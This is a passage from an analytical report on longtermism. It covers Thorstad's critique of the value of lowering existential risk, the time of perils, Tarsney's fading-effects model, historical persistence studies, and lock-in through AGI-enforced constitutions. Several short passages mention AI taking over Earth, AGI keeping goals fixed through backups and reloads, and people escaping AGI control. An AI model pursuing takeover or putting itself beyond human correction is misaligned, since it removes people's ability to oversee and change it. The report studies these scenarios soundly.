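This compares the sizes of the two gains but not how hard they are to achieve. In the top row, raising the best users' share by one percentage point means doubling it, which may be extremely hard. Almost everybody wants humanity to survive, but whoever would lose a hundredth of the universe has a strong reason to resist. In the middle row, if raising the share by a point takes more than three times as much effort as raising the chance of survival by a point, it is better to work on survival.

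We also don't know who would use resources best, and most groups will nominate themselves. Even so, someone who takes seriously both a world where values converge and one where they don't should mostly act as if they do, rather than grab as much power as possible, provided the best future is worth as much in either world. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who has a billionth of all power in a world where nobody's values converge. If a lifetime of ambition multiplies that power by 100, the future might rise from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be worth to that person if they ruled everything. Now suppose that values do converge, and that humanity has an 80% chance of survival and would achieve 10% of the best value if it survived. Improving the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would gain almost as much, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a lifetime's work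 could improve it by more.

If value has an upper limit, the division of resources matters less. If a few thousand good star systems are enough to bring value close to that limit, it hardly matters whether the best users hold 30% or 31% of the resources. But this assumes that the other groups do nothing terrible with the rest. If there is no limit to badness, the size of their share may matter enormously.

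### When many groups average out

So far the best users have been treated as a single bloc. Suppose instead that a vast number of groups settle space and that each independently has a 30% chance of using its share well. The overall proportion of resources used well will be close to 30%, just as the proportion of heads in a million coin tosses is close to a half. The table gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the proportion typically falls from 30%.

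| Number of equal, independent groups | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 percentage points |
| 10 | 14 percentage points |
| 100 | 5 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 percentage points |

With a million groups, almost every surviving future would be worth about 0.3, while extinction would be worth 0, so the possible futures would form two narrow clusters with nothing between them. Division into enough groups therefore seems to restore the pattern it was supposed to break, and to make surviving until space is settled the main thing worth working on.

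This objection holds only if the groups are independent and similar in size. If they all use similar AI advisers or descend from the same culture, they will tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two groups, the standard deviation never falls below about 14 points, however many groups there are. If one group holds half of all resources, its choices alone produce a standard deviation of about 23 points.

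Even a perfectly predictable total may be easy to change. A casino can predict almost exactly what share of bets it will win in a year, but it can also change that share by changing the rules. If a treaty or better education raised each group's chance of using its resources well from 30% to 31%, the expected share of groups that did so would rise by one percentage point, whether there were ten groups or a million.

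The objection succeeds if we can reach only a few of the groups. Making one group in a million certain to use its share well adds less than a millionth of the best possible value, so it is worthwhile only if influencing a small group takes correspondingly little effort. But the objection fails if we can affect something that all the groups will inherit. The best time to do that would be before they separate, and how much we could achieve then depends on whether the first division of space would last.

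## How much is gained by lowering existential risk in one century?

People who survive this century's dangers will face the next century's. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that this makes surviving now worth much less than Bostrom supposed. Many people who work on existential risk believe both that the risk is high, perhaps 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, even if value is additive and we should maximise expected value.

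### A model with constant risk

Thorstad starts from a model that Toby Ord developed. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that the risk of extinction in each century is r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Write V for the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − r, humanity survives this century, which yields v and leaves it with the same prospects as before, so

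V = (1 − r)(v + V).

Rearranging gives rV = (1 − r)v, and therefore

V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

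Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. Since surviving is worth 5v, the future's expected value rises from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk were 2% in every century, halving this century's risk would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, but surviving would be worth 50v, so the gain would again be 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk completely gains no more than v.

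If we measure the reduction in percentage points instead of as a fraction of the risk, each point is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one point from one century's risk gains 0.05v when the risk is 20% in every century and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Bostrom estimated that lowering existential risk by one in a hundred million is worth 100 million lives, counting only life on Earth and assuming a billion people are alive at a time. If the population is the same and the risk is a constant 20% per century, lowering this century's risk by the same amount is worth 50 lives (10^-8 × 10^9 / 0.2).

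Later centuries may be better or more populous than ours, so Thorstad also lets value grow over time. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v, compared with 0.1v without growth. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed, the cut is worth about 60v. With cubic growth and a constant risk of 0.2%, a 10% cut would be worth about 75 million v. Growth can therefore make the cut astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

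Reducing risk for longer also helps less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds 10v to the value of the future. Halving a 20% risk in every future century raises that value from 4v to 9v.

### Why the argument needs a time of perils

The best way to combine high risk now with astronomical value is to suppose that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose this period lasts N centuries, including the present one, with a risk of r in each, and that the risk then falls permanently to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

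f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain if humanity never reaches safety, and it is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when the risk during the perils is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
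|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

For lowering risk in one century to gain much, the perils must be short as well as temporary. Someone who faces a 20% risk of death on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive it. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

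A short time of perils can restore Bostrom's result. If existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to one in ten million per century, the reduction he considers, one in a hundred million, is worth about 80 million lives instead of 50 lives.

### Whether the danger will pass

Low risk has some precedent, since our species has survived about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of 20% per century. Anyone who thinks the risk is 20% now must therefore believe that it has risen sharply, and it may fall again. But new technology caused the rise, and future technology will be more powerful. Thorstad therefore asks for a reason to expect people to bring the danger under control.

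Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who may grow up to be more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that they don't explain why this should happen quickly or how much it would help. If a country with 5% of the world's people joined a world government, there would be at most twenty times as many lives at stake as in that country alone, and the largest countries already contain more than 15%. This would greatly increase the incentive to reduce risk, but the argument works only if risk falls by a factor of thousands. More patient institutions might also help, but voters could reject a government much more patient than they are.

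Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, risk is proportional to

C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of goods that provide safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. If society divides its resources in the best way, and consumption doesn't raise risk much faster than safety goods lower it, risk may rise for a while and then fall towards zero.

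Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is what makes the world dangerous. Engineered pandemics and misaligned AI result from new technology, and safety research may also produce dangerous technology. For example, a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Societies are also unlikely to divide their resources in the best way because, as Bostrom argued, they neglect public goods such as safety.

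Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk this century at about one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, so nearly all the danger comes from people. A few colonists on Mars would probably not be a serious obstacle to an AI that had taken over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but founding them could take thousands of years.

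Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI itself could end the time of perils, though this argument matters a great deal to people who worry about AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his papers, distinguishes dangers that recur, such as asteroid strikes, from dangers that people face only once. The arrival of superintelligence may be of the second kind. If humanity survives it, a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also prevent wars and pandemics.

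This is the most plausible route to very low risk, because it includes a mechanism strong enough to deal with all the other dangers. But whoever could prevent every catastrophe for millions of years would probably control much else, including which values people could live by. If the perils end this way, who or what takes control could matter as much as surviving until then.

### Errors in earlier calculations

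In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also examines how other writers have calculated the benefits of reducing risk, and objects first to confusing the risk in one century with the total risk over a very long period. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk in each must average less than about two in a million. A seemingly tiny cut in total risk can therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century, which every later generation would have to maintain.

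The second mistake is to ignore the other dangers that remain after one is reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. Thorstad first adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, then also assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only in this century. The table shows the resulting cost of each extra year of life for three ways of estimating the biological risk.

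| Estimate of biological risk | Original cost | With 20% total risk | Benefit limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Second | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| Third | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. Nearly all the original estimates are lower than that, but none of those in the last column are. These results depend on the 20% risk lasting. If the total risk were 1% per century, the first estimate in the last column would fall to between $13 and $50.

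The third mistake is to assume that the population will be as large as the available resources can support. Fertility in rich countries has been falling for decades, often to below the level that keeps the population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 children per woman. At most about 30 billion people would then be born in the future, even if no catastrophe ever caused extinction.

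Some groups have larger families and might become a growing share of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' wish for a large family. Still, the projection depends on birth rates staying low for many centuries, and it leaves out digital minds, which people could copy. Even if only 30 billion lives are to come, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth up to 300 million lives if humanity faced no other danger, which is a lot but far below Bostrom's larger figures.

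### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that it isn't enough to show that a time of perils is unproven or even improbable. In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of an enormous benefit may outweigh everything else.

Applied to Bostrom's cut of one in a hundred million, suppose we are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% and give the other 1% to a fall to one in ten million after two centuries. The expected gain is

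0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 80 million ≈ 800,000 lives.

This gain is a hundredth of what it would be if we were sure of safety, but 16,000 times what it would be if we were sure of continued danger.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about uncertainty. At the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng thought the risk was at least ten times lower. If we give equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of lasting that long rises to about 18%. The reply also suggests a 5–10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it was not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

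However, uncertainty about a *constant* risk does not raise the expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction. Halving this century's risk gains 0.5v whether the constant risk is 20% or 0.01%, so it also gains 0.5v on average. The uncertainty that matters is whether later risk will be much lower than today's.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) accuses his opponents of assigning convenient probabilities instead of giving evidence. He argues that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, and that most such futures deserve a tiny probability. For a time of perils to make lowering risk this century hugely valuable, risk must be high now, fall soon and very far, and then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. He doubts that the probability of all this is anywhere near 1%, and thinks it is not obviously even one in 100,000.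 He adds that opponents who give the same reply to many objections must multiply the small probabilities together.

Yetter-Chappell answered in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that a time of perils is far more credible than endless carols. He noted that Thorstad, in his paper, had called the case for a time of perils "inconclusive", which is much weaker than showing that its probability is negligible.

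Yetter-Chappell is right about the published argument. At a probability of one in 100,000, the safe future still adds 800 lives to the calculation, sixteen times as many as the dangerous one. Thorstad's objections to the routes to safety don't justify a probability low enough to remove the safe future from the calculation. But he is right that the results then depend on a probability nobody has derived, and they may not persuade a reader who rejects tiny probabilities of vast value.

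*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that advanced technology might create immense value quickly, before humanity dies out. If each century from the third onwards were worth a million times as much as this one, halving this century's risk would gain about 320,000v, even if the risk otherwise stayed at 20% per century forever. Growth that fast would answer Thorstad's model without the assumption of a time of perils, but the claim that it will happen needs its own evidence.

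The 2025 forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David Thorstad* contained more disagreement. One participant, trammell, thought earlier work had refuted Thorstad's main arguments. He claimed that donations to asteroid monitoring do more than twice as much long-term good as the best health charities do in the short term. Another replied that if AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon, preventing asteroid strikes protects a much shorter future. A third thought that most work on extinction risk would only delay extinction slightly and hardly change the chance of settling the universe.

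Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model so that risk and value can change from year to year and a reduction in risk can last for any length of time. In one of his examples, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and a risk of about 0.22% a year adds up to 20% over the first century, then falls to 0.01% a year. By his formula, halving the risk for the first five years gains about 29 years of present value. If the risk never fell, the same reduction would gain only about 2.5 years.

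### Whether high later risk favours trajectory changes

Muñoz Morán leaves actions that improve the value of surviving years for a separate analysis. Thorstad's argument makes reducing risk look less valuable, but that doesn't necessarily favor these actions, since people will also have less time to enjoy better laws or values if humanity dies out soon. Thorstad suggests that his models lower the value of other work on the long-term future.

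The following comparison is this report's own arithmetic. Write W for the expected value of this century and everything after it if humanity survives the century, whatever the later risk may be. The future is now worth (1 − r)W. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × r × W. Making this and every later century better by a proportion k gains k × (1 − r) × W. The two gains are equal when

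k × (1 − r) × W = f × r × W,

which means that

k = f × r/(1 − r).

W appears on both sides and cancels. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.5, k is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth as much as making the whole future 12.5% better, whether later risk is high or low. Each is worth 0.5v if risk stays at 20%, and 100v if it falls to 0.1% after this century.

This holds only if the improvement is permanent. The last column of the table gives the improvement needed if it lasted just ten centuries.

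| Risk in each later century | Gain from halving this century's risk | Equivalent permanent improvement | Equivalent ten-century improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 12.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 10v | 12.5% | 131% |
| 0.1% | 100v | 12.5% | 1,256% |

A high risk of extinction in later centuries favours temporary trajectory changes. If humanity will probably die out within a few centuries anyway, an improvement that lasts ten centuries is almost as good as a permanent one. But a temporary improvement is worth much less than survival if humanity will probably last a thousand centuries.

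High existential risk in later centuries counts against improvements that start late, such as better rules for dividing up distant galaxies, because humanity may not survive to benefit from them. An improvement that begins in the third century must be about 20% to match the risk cut if later risk is 20% per century, but only 12.5% if later risk is 0.1%.

### Areas under a curve

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses a graph to compare a wider range of changes. The height of the curve at any time is the value humanity is producing per year, and the area under the curve is the total value of the future. The value of a change is the new area minus the old one. This method requires value to add up over time, so it does not work for theories that put a ceiling on the total.

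Suppose the future lasts T years and the curve of its value over time has an average height of H. A fixed gain raises the whole curve by g and adds an area of g × T. Saving a species or a great work of art from permanent destruction might be such a gain. A proportional improvement, which Ord calls an enhancement, stretches the curve upwards by a fraction k and adds k × H × T. Better values might do this if people adopted them just before lock-in.

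Averting a catastrophe affects expected value in the same way as an enhancement, because it multiplies the whole area. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies expected value by 81/80, so it is worth as much as a 1.25% enhancement. By the same calculation, a rise from 80% to 90% gives the 12.5% found above.

A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. Its value depends on whether it also brings the end closer. If an outside event such as the death of the Sun fixes the end date, people spend the time they have saved at the curve's final height, which is a benefit if that height is above the average. If the end comes sooner, they pass through the same history in less time, and the area under the curve shrinks.

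An advancement slides the curve to the left, so that everything happens, say, a year earlier. If the end date is fixed, this replaces a year at today's height with a year at the final height. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we know too little about how progress affects the date of humanity's end to be confident that advancing progress is good.

The table applies Ord's formulas to a made-up future whose height is 1 now, 80 on average and 100 at the end. The gains are in years of present value and leave out the 20% risk that humanity fails to survive the near future. Including that risk would reduce them all in the same proportion.

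| Change | Future lasts 1 million years | Future lasts 10 million years |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, end date fixed | 99 | 99 |
| Advancement of one year, end also a year earlier | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, end date fixed | 198,000 | 1.98 million |
| 1% speed-up, end also earlier | −792,000 | −7.92 million |
| Fixed gain of 0.01 a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% enhancement | 800,000 | 8 million |
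| Survival raised from 80% to 81% | 1 million | 10 million |

An advancement is not worth more if the future is longer, which is why Bostrom could rank safety so far above speed. But a longer future raises the value of an enhancement just as much as that of averting a catastrophe. The value of a fixed gain also grows with the future's length, but not with its height. If the average height were 8,000 instead of 80, the fixed gain would still be worth 10,000 over a million years, while the enhancement would be worth 80 million.

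Ord thinks averting a catastrophe has one large advantage, because nobody can undo extinction later. Many apparent enhancements and speed-ups, by contrast, would have happened anyway. Farming, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only brought it forward. If people would have made the same 1% enhancement a century later, and each year's value stays near today's level until then, making it now adds about one year's worth of that value instead of 800,000.

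## Can changes short of catastrophe last indefinitely?

An improvement that fades after a thousand years is worth much less than survival if humanity has a long future. The case against maxipok therefore depends on there being changes that last for millions of years without being existential catastrophes. Persistence sceptics think there are no such changes, because the effects of every event short of extinction eventually fade.

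### The case that changes wash out

The dynastic struggles of Old Kingdom Egypt must have mattered a great deal to people at the time. More than 4,000 years later, nobody can say whether life today would be better if the losers had won. Peter Abelard was one of the boldest theologians of the twelfth century, but it is hard to name any effect on modern values that he could have foreseen. Even 4,000 years is a short period in this debate, because the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, which is 250,000 times as long.

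Later generations can also repair most of the flaws they inherit. A flaw that nobody could ever repair, such as a tyranny with unbeatable weapons, may count as an existential catastrophe, and followers of maxipok would then have a reason to prevent it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill says a counterexample requires that history could easily have gone another way, that the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that it changes how good we should expect the future to be. To count against maxipok, the change must also fall short of an existential catastrophe.

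### Beckstead's permanent but undramatic flaws

Beckstead tentatively suggested some flaws that might never go away, although each would cost only part of the future's value.

Suppose a market divides up resources early in the settlement of space, and people get shares in proportion to their wealth. If the people who would use the resources best are poor, they will get little, and the owners may never give up the rest. Or suppose a constitution unfairly favours certain classes, and changing it takes a large supermajority. The favoured classes could block reform for ever. Entrenched standards like the QWERTY keyboard might last too. Beckstead thought a single bad standard could waste only a tiny share of the future's value, though there might be many of them.

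These examples count against the claim that every permanent flaw is an existential catastrophe, but they do not show that the flaws would be permanent. A supermajority rule makes reform rare but still possible. If reform has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding in any year, the unfair constitution has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For it to have at least an even chance of lasting a billion years, the annual chance of reform could be no higher than about one in 1.4 billion. Owners of distant galaxies could likewise sell them, lose them in a war or change their minds about how to use them.

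### Tarsney's model of fading effects

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) turns the worry about fading effects into a calculation. A donor can spend $1 million on helping people now or on putting the world into a better state, in the hope that it will stay there. Tarsney's main example of a better state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. He starts counting the long-term benefits 1,000 years from now, when we can no longer predict particular events.

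Later events can cancel the donor's effect in two ways. A new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken humanity's place. Similarly, a coup could cancel the effect of a political reform, and so could a later movement that would have won the same reform anyway.

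Write p for the amount by which the donation raises the probability of the better state, v for the extra value of that state each year, and r for the yearly rate of cancelling events. The chance that nothing has cancelled the effect after t years is e^(−rt). If civilisation stays on Earth and v is constant, adding up all the future years gives roughly

expected gain = p × v / r.

Tarsney chooses cautious figures. He supposes that if everyone worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the probability of survival by one percentage point. A donation of $1 million buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the probability by p = 2 × 10^-14. If the Earth supports six billion healthy people, v is six billion healthy years of life per year. Multiplying p by v gives 0.00012 healthy years of life for each year that the effect lasts.

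The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares this with public health programmes that produce 10,000 healthy years per $1 million. To match them, the donor's effect would have to last about 83 million years on average (10,000 / 0.00012).

The result is very different if people settle the stars, because Tarsney then lets value grow roughly with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts longer also applies to far more people. In the 2020 version, the donation is worth 11 times as much as giving cash to the poor if the rate of cancelling events is one in 10,000 a year, and about 111,000 times as much if the rate is one in 100,000.

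The table gives the highest rates, from Thornley's summary of the later version, at which the long-term donation does better. The last column converts each rate into the time by which there is an even chance that something has cancelled the effect.

| Assumptions | Highest rate per year | Even chance of cancellation after |
|---|---|---|
| People settle the stars | 0.000135 | 5,100 years |
| People stay on Earth | 0.000000012 | 58 million years |
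| People stay on Earth, less cautious figures | 0.006 | 116 years |

In the last row, the donation lowers existential risk by one in ten billion and the Earth holds 100 times its present value. Tarsney considers 0.000135 near the high end of plausible rates, so the donation probably passes that test. He thinks the Earth-bound threshold in the second row is extremely demanding, because new intelligent species might evolve more often than that on their own.

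Tarsney says that the model also applies to attempts to improve institutions or values, but he expects their effects to fade faster than those of preventing extinction. People can more easily undo a reform, or achieve it later if we fail to achieve it now. Suppose humanity stays on Earth, and the annual rate of events that would cancel the benefit is one in a million for survival and one in 1,000 for a reform that makes civilisation 5% better. To do as much good as work on survival, work on the reform would have to raise the probability of success by 20,000 times as much. If people settle the stars, the gap is far larger.

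A few very persistent reforms can account for most of an average, though. If 99 reforms out of 100 last for a century and the other lasts for a million years, the average is about 10,100 years. A donor who can't tell which reform will last can still use that average in an expected-value calculation. But the sceptic can fairly ask why we should believe that even one reform in 100 would last so long.

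Constant change is not enough to wash out an improvement, either. Suppose a society's moral values get one step better or worse each century, with equal probability. If we raise them by one step now, their expected level is one step higher in every later century, even though no particular set of values lasts. Tarsney notes that his model leaves out this case. The improvement washes out only if something pulls societies back towards a common level, as later reform or competition between societies might.

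Tarsney also describes a possibility that is a problem for both maxipok and its rivals. A large civilisation might persist but move unpredictably between good and bad states, so that its quality at any one time would not last. Preventing extinction would then have a lasting effect, but the expected value of doing so might be close to zero if the bad periods were about as bad as the good ones were good.

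### Evidence from history

Economists have found effects that last for centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied a forced labour system that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. Communities inside a fixed boundary had to send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside the boundary with places just outside it, since they were otherwise similar. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside consumed about 25% less than those outside.

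The longest-lasting effects may be cultural. *Persecution Perpetuated*, by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012), compared German towns that had massacres of Jews during the Black Death with towns that did not. Almost 600 years later, the towns with medieval massacres had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi party. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders reduces such differences over time.

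Some of this research may exaggerate persistence. Nearby places tend to be alike for many reasons, so a map of some medieval custom can match a map of modern incomes by accident. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, reanalysed more than two dozen studies and replaced their historical variables with artificial patterns that varied smoothly across the map. For most of the studies, these patterns often explained the modern data at least as well. Researchers also have more reason to study old events that seem to have had lasting effects than the many that had none.

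Even at face value, 600 years is too short for most of Tarsney's thresholds. A difference that halves every 600 years fades at a rate of about 0.0012 a year, nearly nine times the threshold for a civilisation that settles the stars. That rate meets the less cautious Earth-bound threshold of 0.006, but this threshold is for saving the whole of civilisation. For a reform that makes civilisation 5% better, the threshold falls to 0.0003, which a 600-year half-life does not meet unless the money is also much more likely to bring the reform about.

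The historical studies also rely on hindsight, whereas a donor must know in advance which changes will do good. Tarsney cites Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political and economic forecasts become little better than chance within about five years. He knows of no set of forecasts for more than a century ahead that would be suitable for testing our foresight over longer periods. We therefore have examples of changes that persisted for centuries, but none of someone successfully planning an improvement thousands of years ahead.

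### Why the future might change less than the past

The world has changed constantly so far, but that does not guarantee it always will. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. He argues that new technology could remove the main causes of change.

One reason changes don't last is that rulers die and their successors want different things. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, he might have lived indefinitely and filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. Another reason is that children grow up to disagree with their parents, but people who design digital minds could choose what those minds want. A dictator might then need no secret police, because his subjects would sincerely support him.

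This could happen in a democracy too. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might unintentionally end it. People might also learn to edit their own convictions, and a religious believer could then make his faith unshakeable, perhaps because his neighbours expected him to.

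New inventions and foreign enemies have upset many regimes. At technological maturity there would be few inventions left to make, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. MacAskill assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, will probably arrive within our lifetimes and make both possible within years or decades. If they took many centuries instead, people alive now would have much less influence over the result.

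### Institutions enforced by AI

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, named this as a weak point of his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later wrote a much fuller account, *AGI and Lock-In*. In MacAskill's summary of their argument, a government that rules the whole world could preserve a constitution as follows:

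1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. It keeps copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many different places.
4. It reloads an original copy from time to time, to check that the working systems still have the right goals after years of learning.

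MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. A world government isn't essential, because one country could do the same within its borders and keep a stable share of global power. Two countries could also build their armies to enforce a treaty, provided that each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to be sure what goals those systems have.

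Backups can make accidental loss extremely unlikely. Suppose ten archives each have a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and engineers always replace any that are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10^-20, which adds up to about one in 100 billion over a billion years. But a single cause might destroy them all. If an attack that reaches every archive happens once in a million years on average, the constitution will last only about a million years, however many archives there are.

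The first step is also a large assumption, because AI alignment researchers are trying to work out how to give an AGI a complex goal that it will reliably pursue. If they fail, an AGI might still lock in a set of goals, but not the ones its makers intended.

### Would fixed goals keep society fixed?

An AGI with unchanging goals might still change what it does as it learns more. Suppose its constitution requires it to protect all conscious beings. It might let people own and delete digital minds while the evidence suggested that these minds felt nothing, then forbid this when new evidence suggested that they suffered. Society would become very different under the same goal. Someone who wanted to preserve a particular way of life would have failed, but the choice of goal would still have mattered, because an AGI that served only one ruler's wishes might have learned the same facts and done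 nothing.

Concepts may also stop applying as the world changes. A constitution that gives each person one vote doesn't settle what to do if two people merge their minds or one person makes a thousand copies of herself. Reloading the original AGI may not help, because it would have to learn about the past million years to understand the question, and that learning may change it. The government could teach many copies separately and act only when they agreed. This would catch random drift, but not a change that the learning caused in all of them.

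Copying and error correction can preserve a computer file perfectly, but this guarantees stable goals only if the goals in the file stay separate from everything else the system learns. If an AGI keeps its goals and knowledge in the same weights, its builders can't simply restore the goals without affecting its new knowledge.

People could also escape by chance. If there is one chance in a million each year that the AGI behaves oddly enough for people to escape its control, they will probably escape within 700,000 years. The police robots could correct many such faults before anyone exploited them, but they would have to be extraordinarily reliable to keep doing so for a billion years.

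These objections make perfect stability for a billion years doubtful, but lock-in can be important without it. A constitution with a 1% chance of lasting a billion years has an expected lifespan of at least ten million years, far longer than anything in the historical studies. The objections would defeat the argument if they implied that AI-enforced institutions always fail within a few thousand years, but none of them is a reason to expect that.

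The values people lock in may also not be the ones longtermists hope for. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could lock in, but think concern for the long-term future is unlikely to be among them while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. If they are right, lock-in would make changes last, but many of them might be bad.

### Star systems that are easier to defend than attack

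Space settlement might make the division of resources permanent even if no government ruled everyone. Different groups could claim different star systems, perhaps soon after AGI arrives, and then fortify them. If even a much stronger attacker can't capture a fortified system, the first division of space may last indefinitely, and each group's values may last along with its territory. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so most of the future's value could depend on that first division.

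*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage. Star systems are far apart, and aiming at anything across light years is hard. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to capture.

Dust might work because collisions at interstellar speeds release so much energy. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a spacecraft needs over 40 years to reach the nearest star, and hitting a single gram of dust at that speed releases as much energy as about 100 tonnes of TNT. But an attacker could also fire grams of matter at the defenders, whose planets and large structures follow predictable orbits, while an attacking fleet can spread out and change course. A threat to destroy the prize also deters only attackers who want to use it, since one who wants to eliminate a rival might welcome its destruction.

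MacAskill and Assadi say only that defence dominance seems plausible. Nobody has fought a war between star systems, and the argument has to hold for weapons that nobody has invented. Even if defence usually wins, and each system has only one chance in 10,000 of changing hands in a century, about half of all systems will have changed hands at least once after 700,000 years.

The first division can still matter after territory changes hands. If every group is equally likely to win or lose territory, each group's *expected* share stays the same even as the borders move. But if some values make groups better at war, groups with those values will tend to gain territory whatever the first division was. The first division would then matter less and less, as the sceptic predicts.

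A group that successfully defends its star against foreign armies can also still change from within. The inhabitants could revolt, convert to a new religion or sell the star. The group would also need something like an AI-enforced constitution for its values to last as long as its borders.

### From ten years in power to permanent rule

Even a short dictatorship could have permanent effects if people develop the means of lock-in soon. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator whose power is at first secure for only ten years. He uses that time to develop ways of staying in power for another 20. If AGI arrives within those 20 years, he can use it to make his rule permanent. A historian who knew only about the first decade would expect the regime to fall and its effects to fade.

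To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the dictator has a 30% chance of securing the extra 20 years, AGI then has a 50% chance of arriving in time, and he has a 40% chance of using it successfully. His chance of permanent rule is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If his permanent rule would halve the future's value, the coup that brought him to power reduces that value by 3% in expectation.

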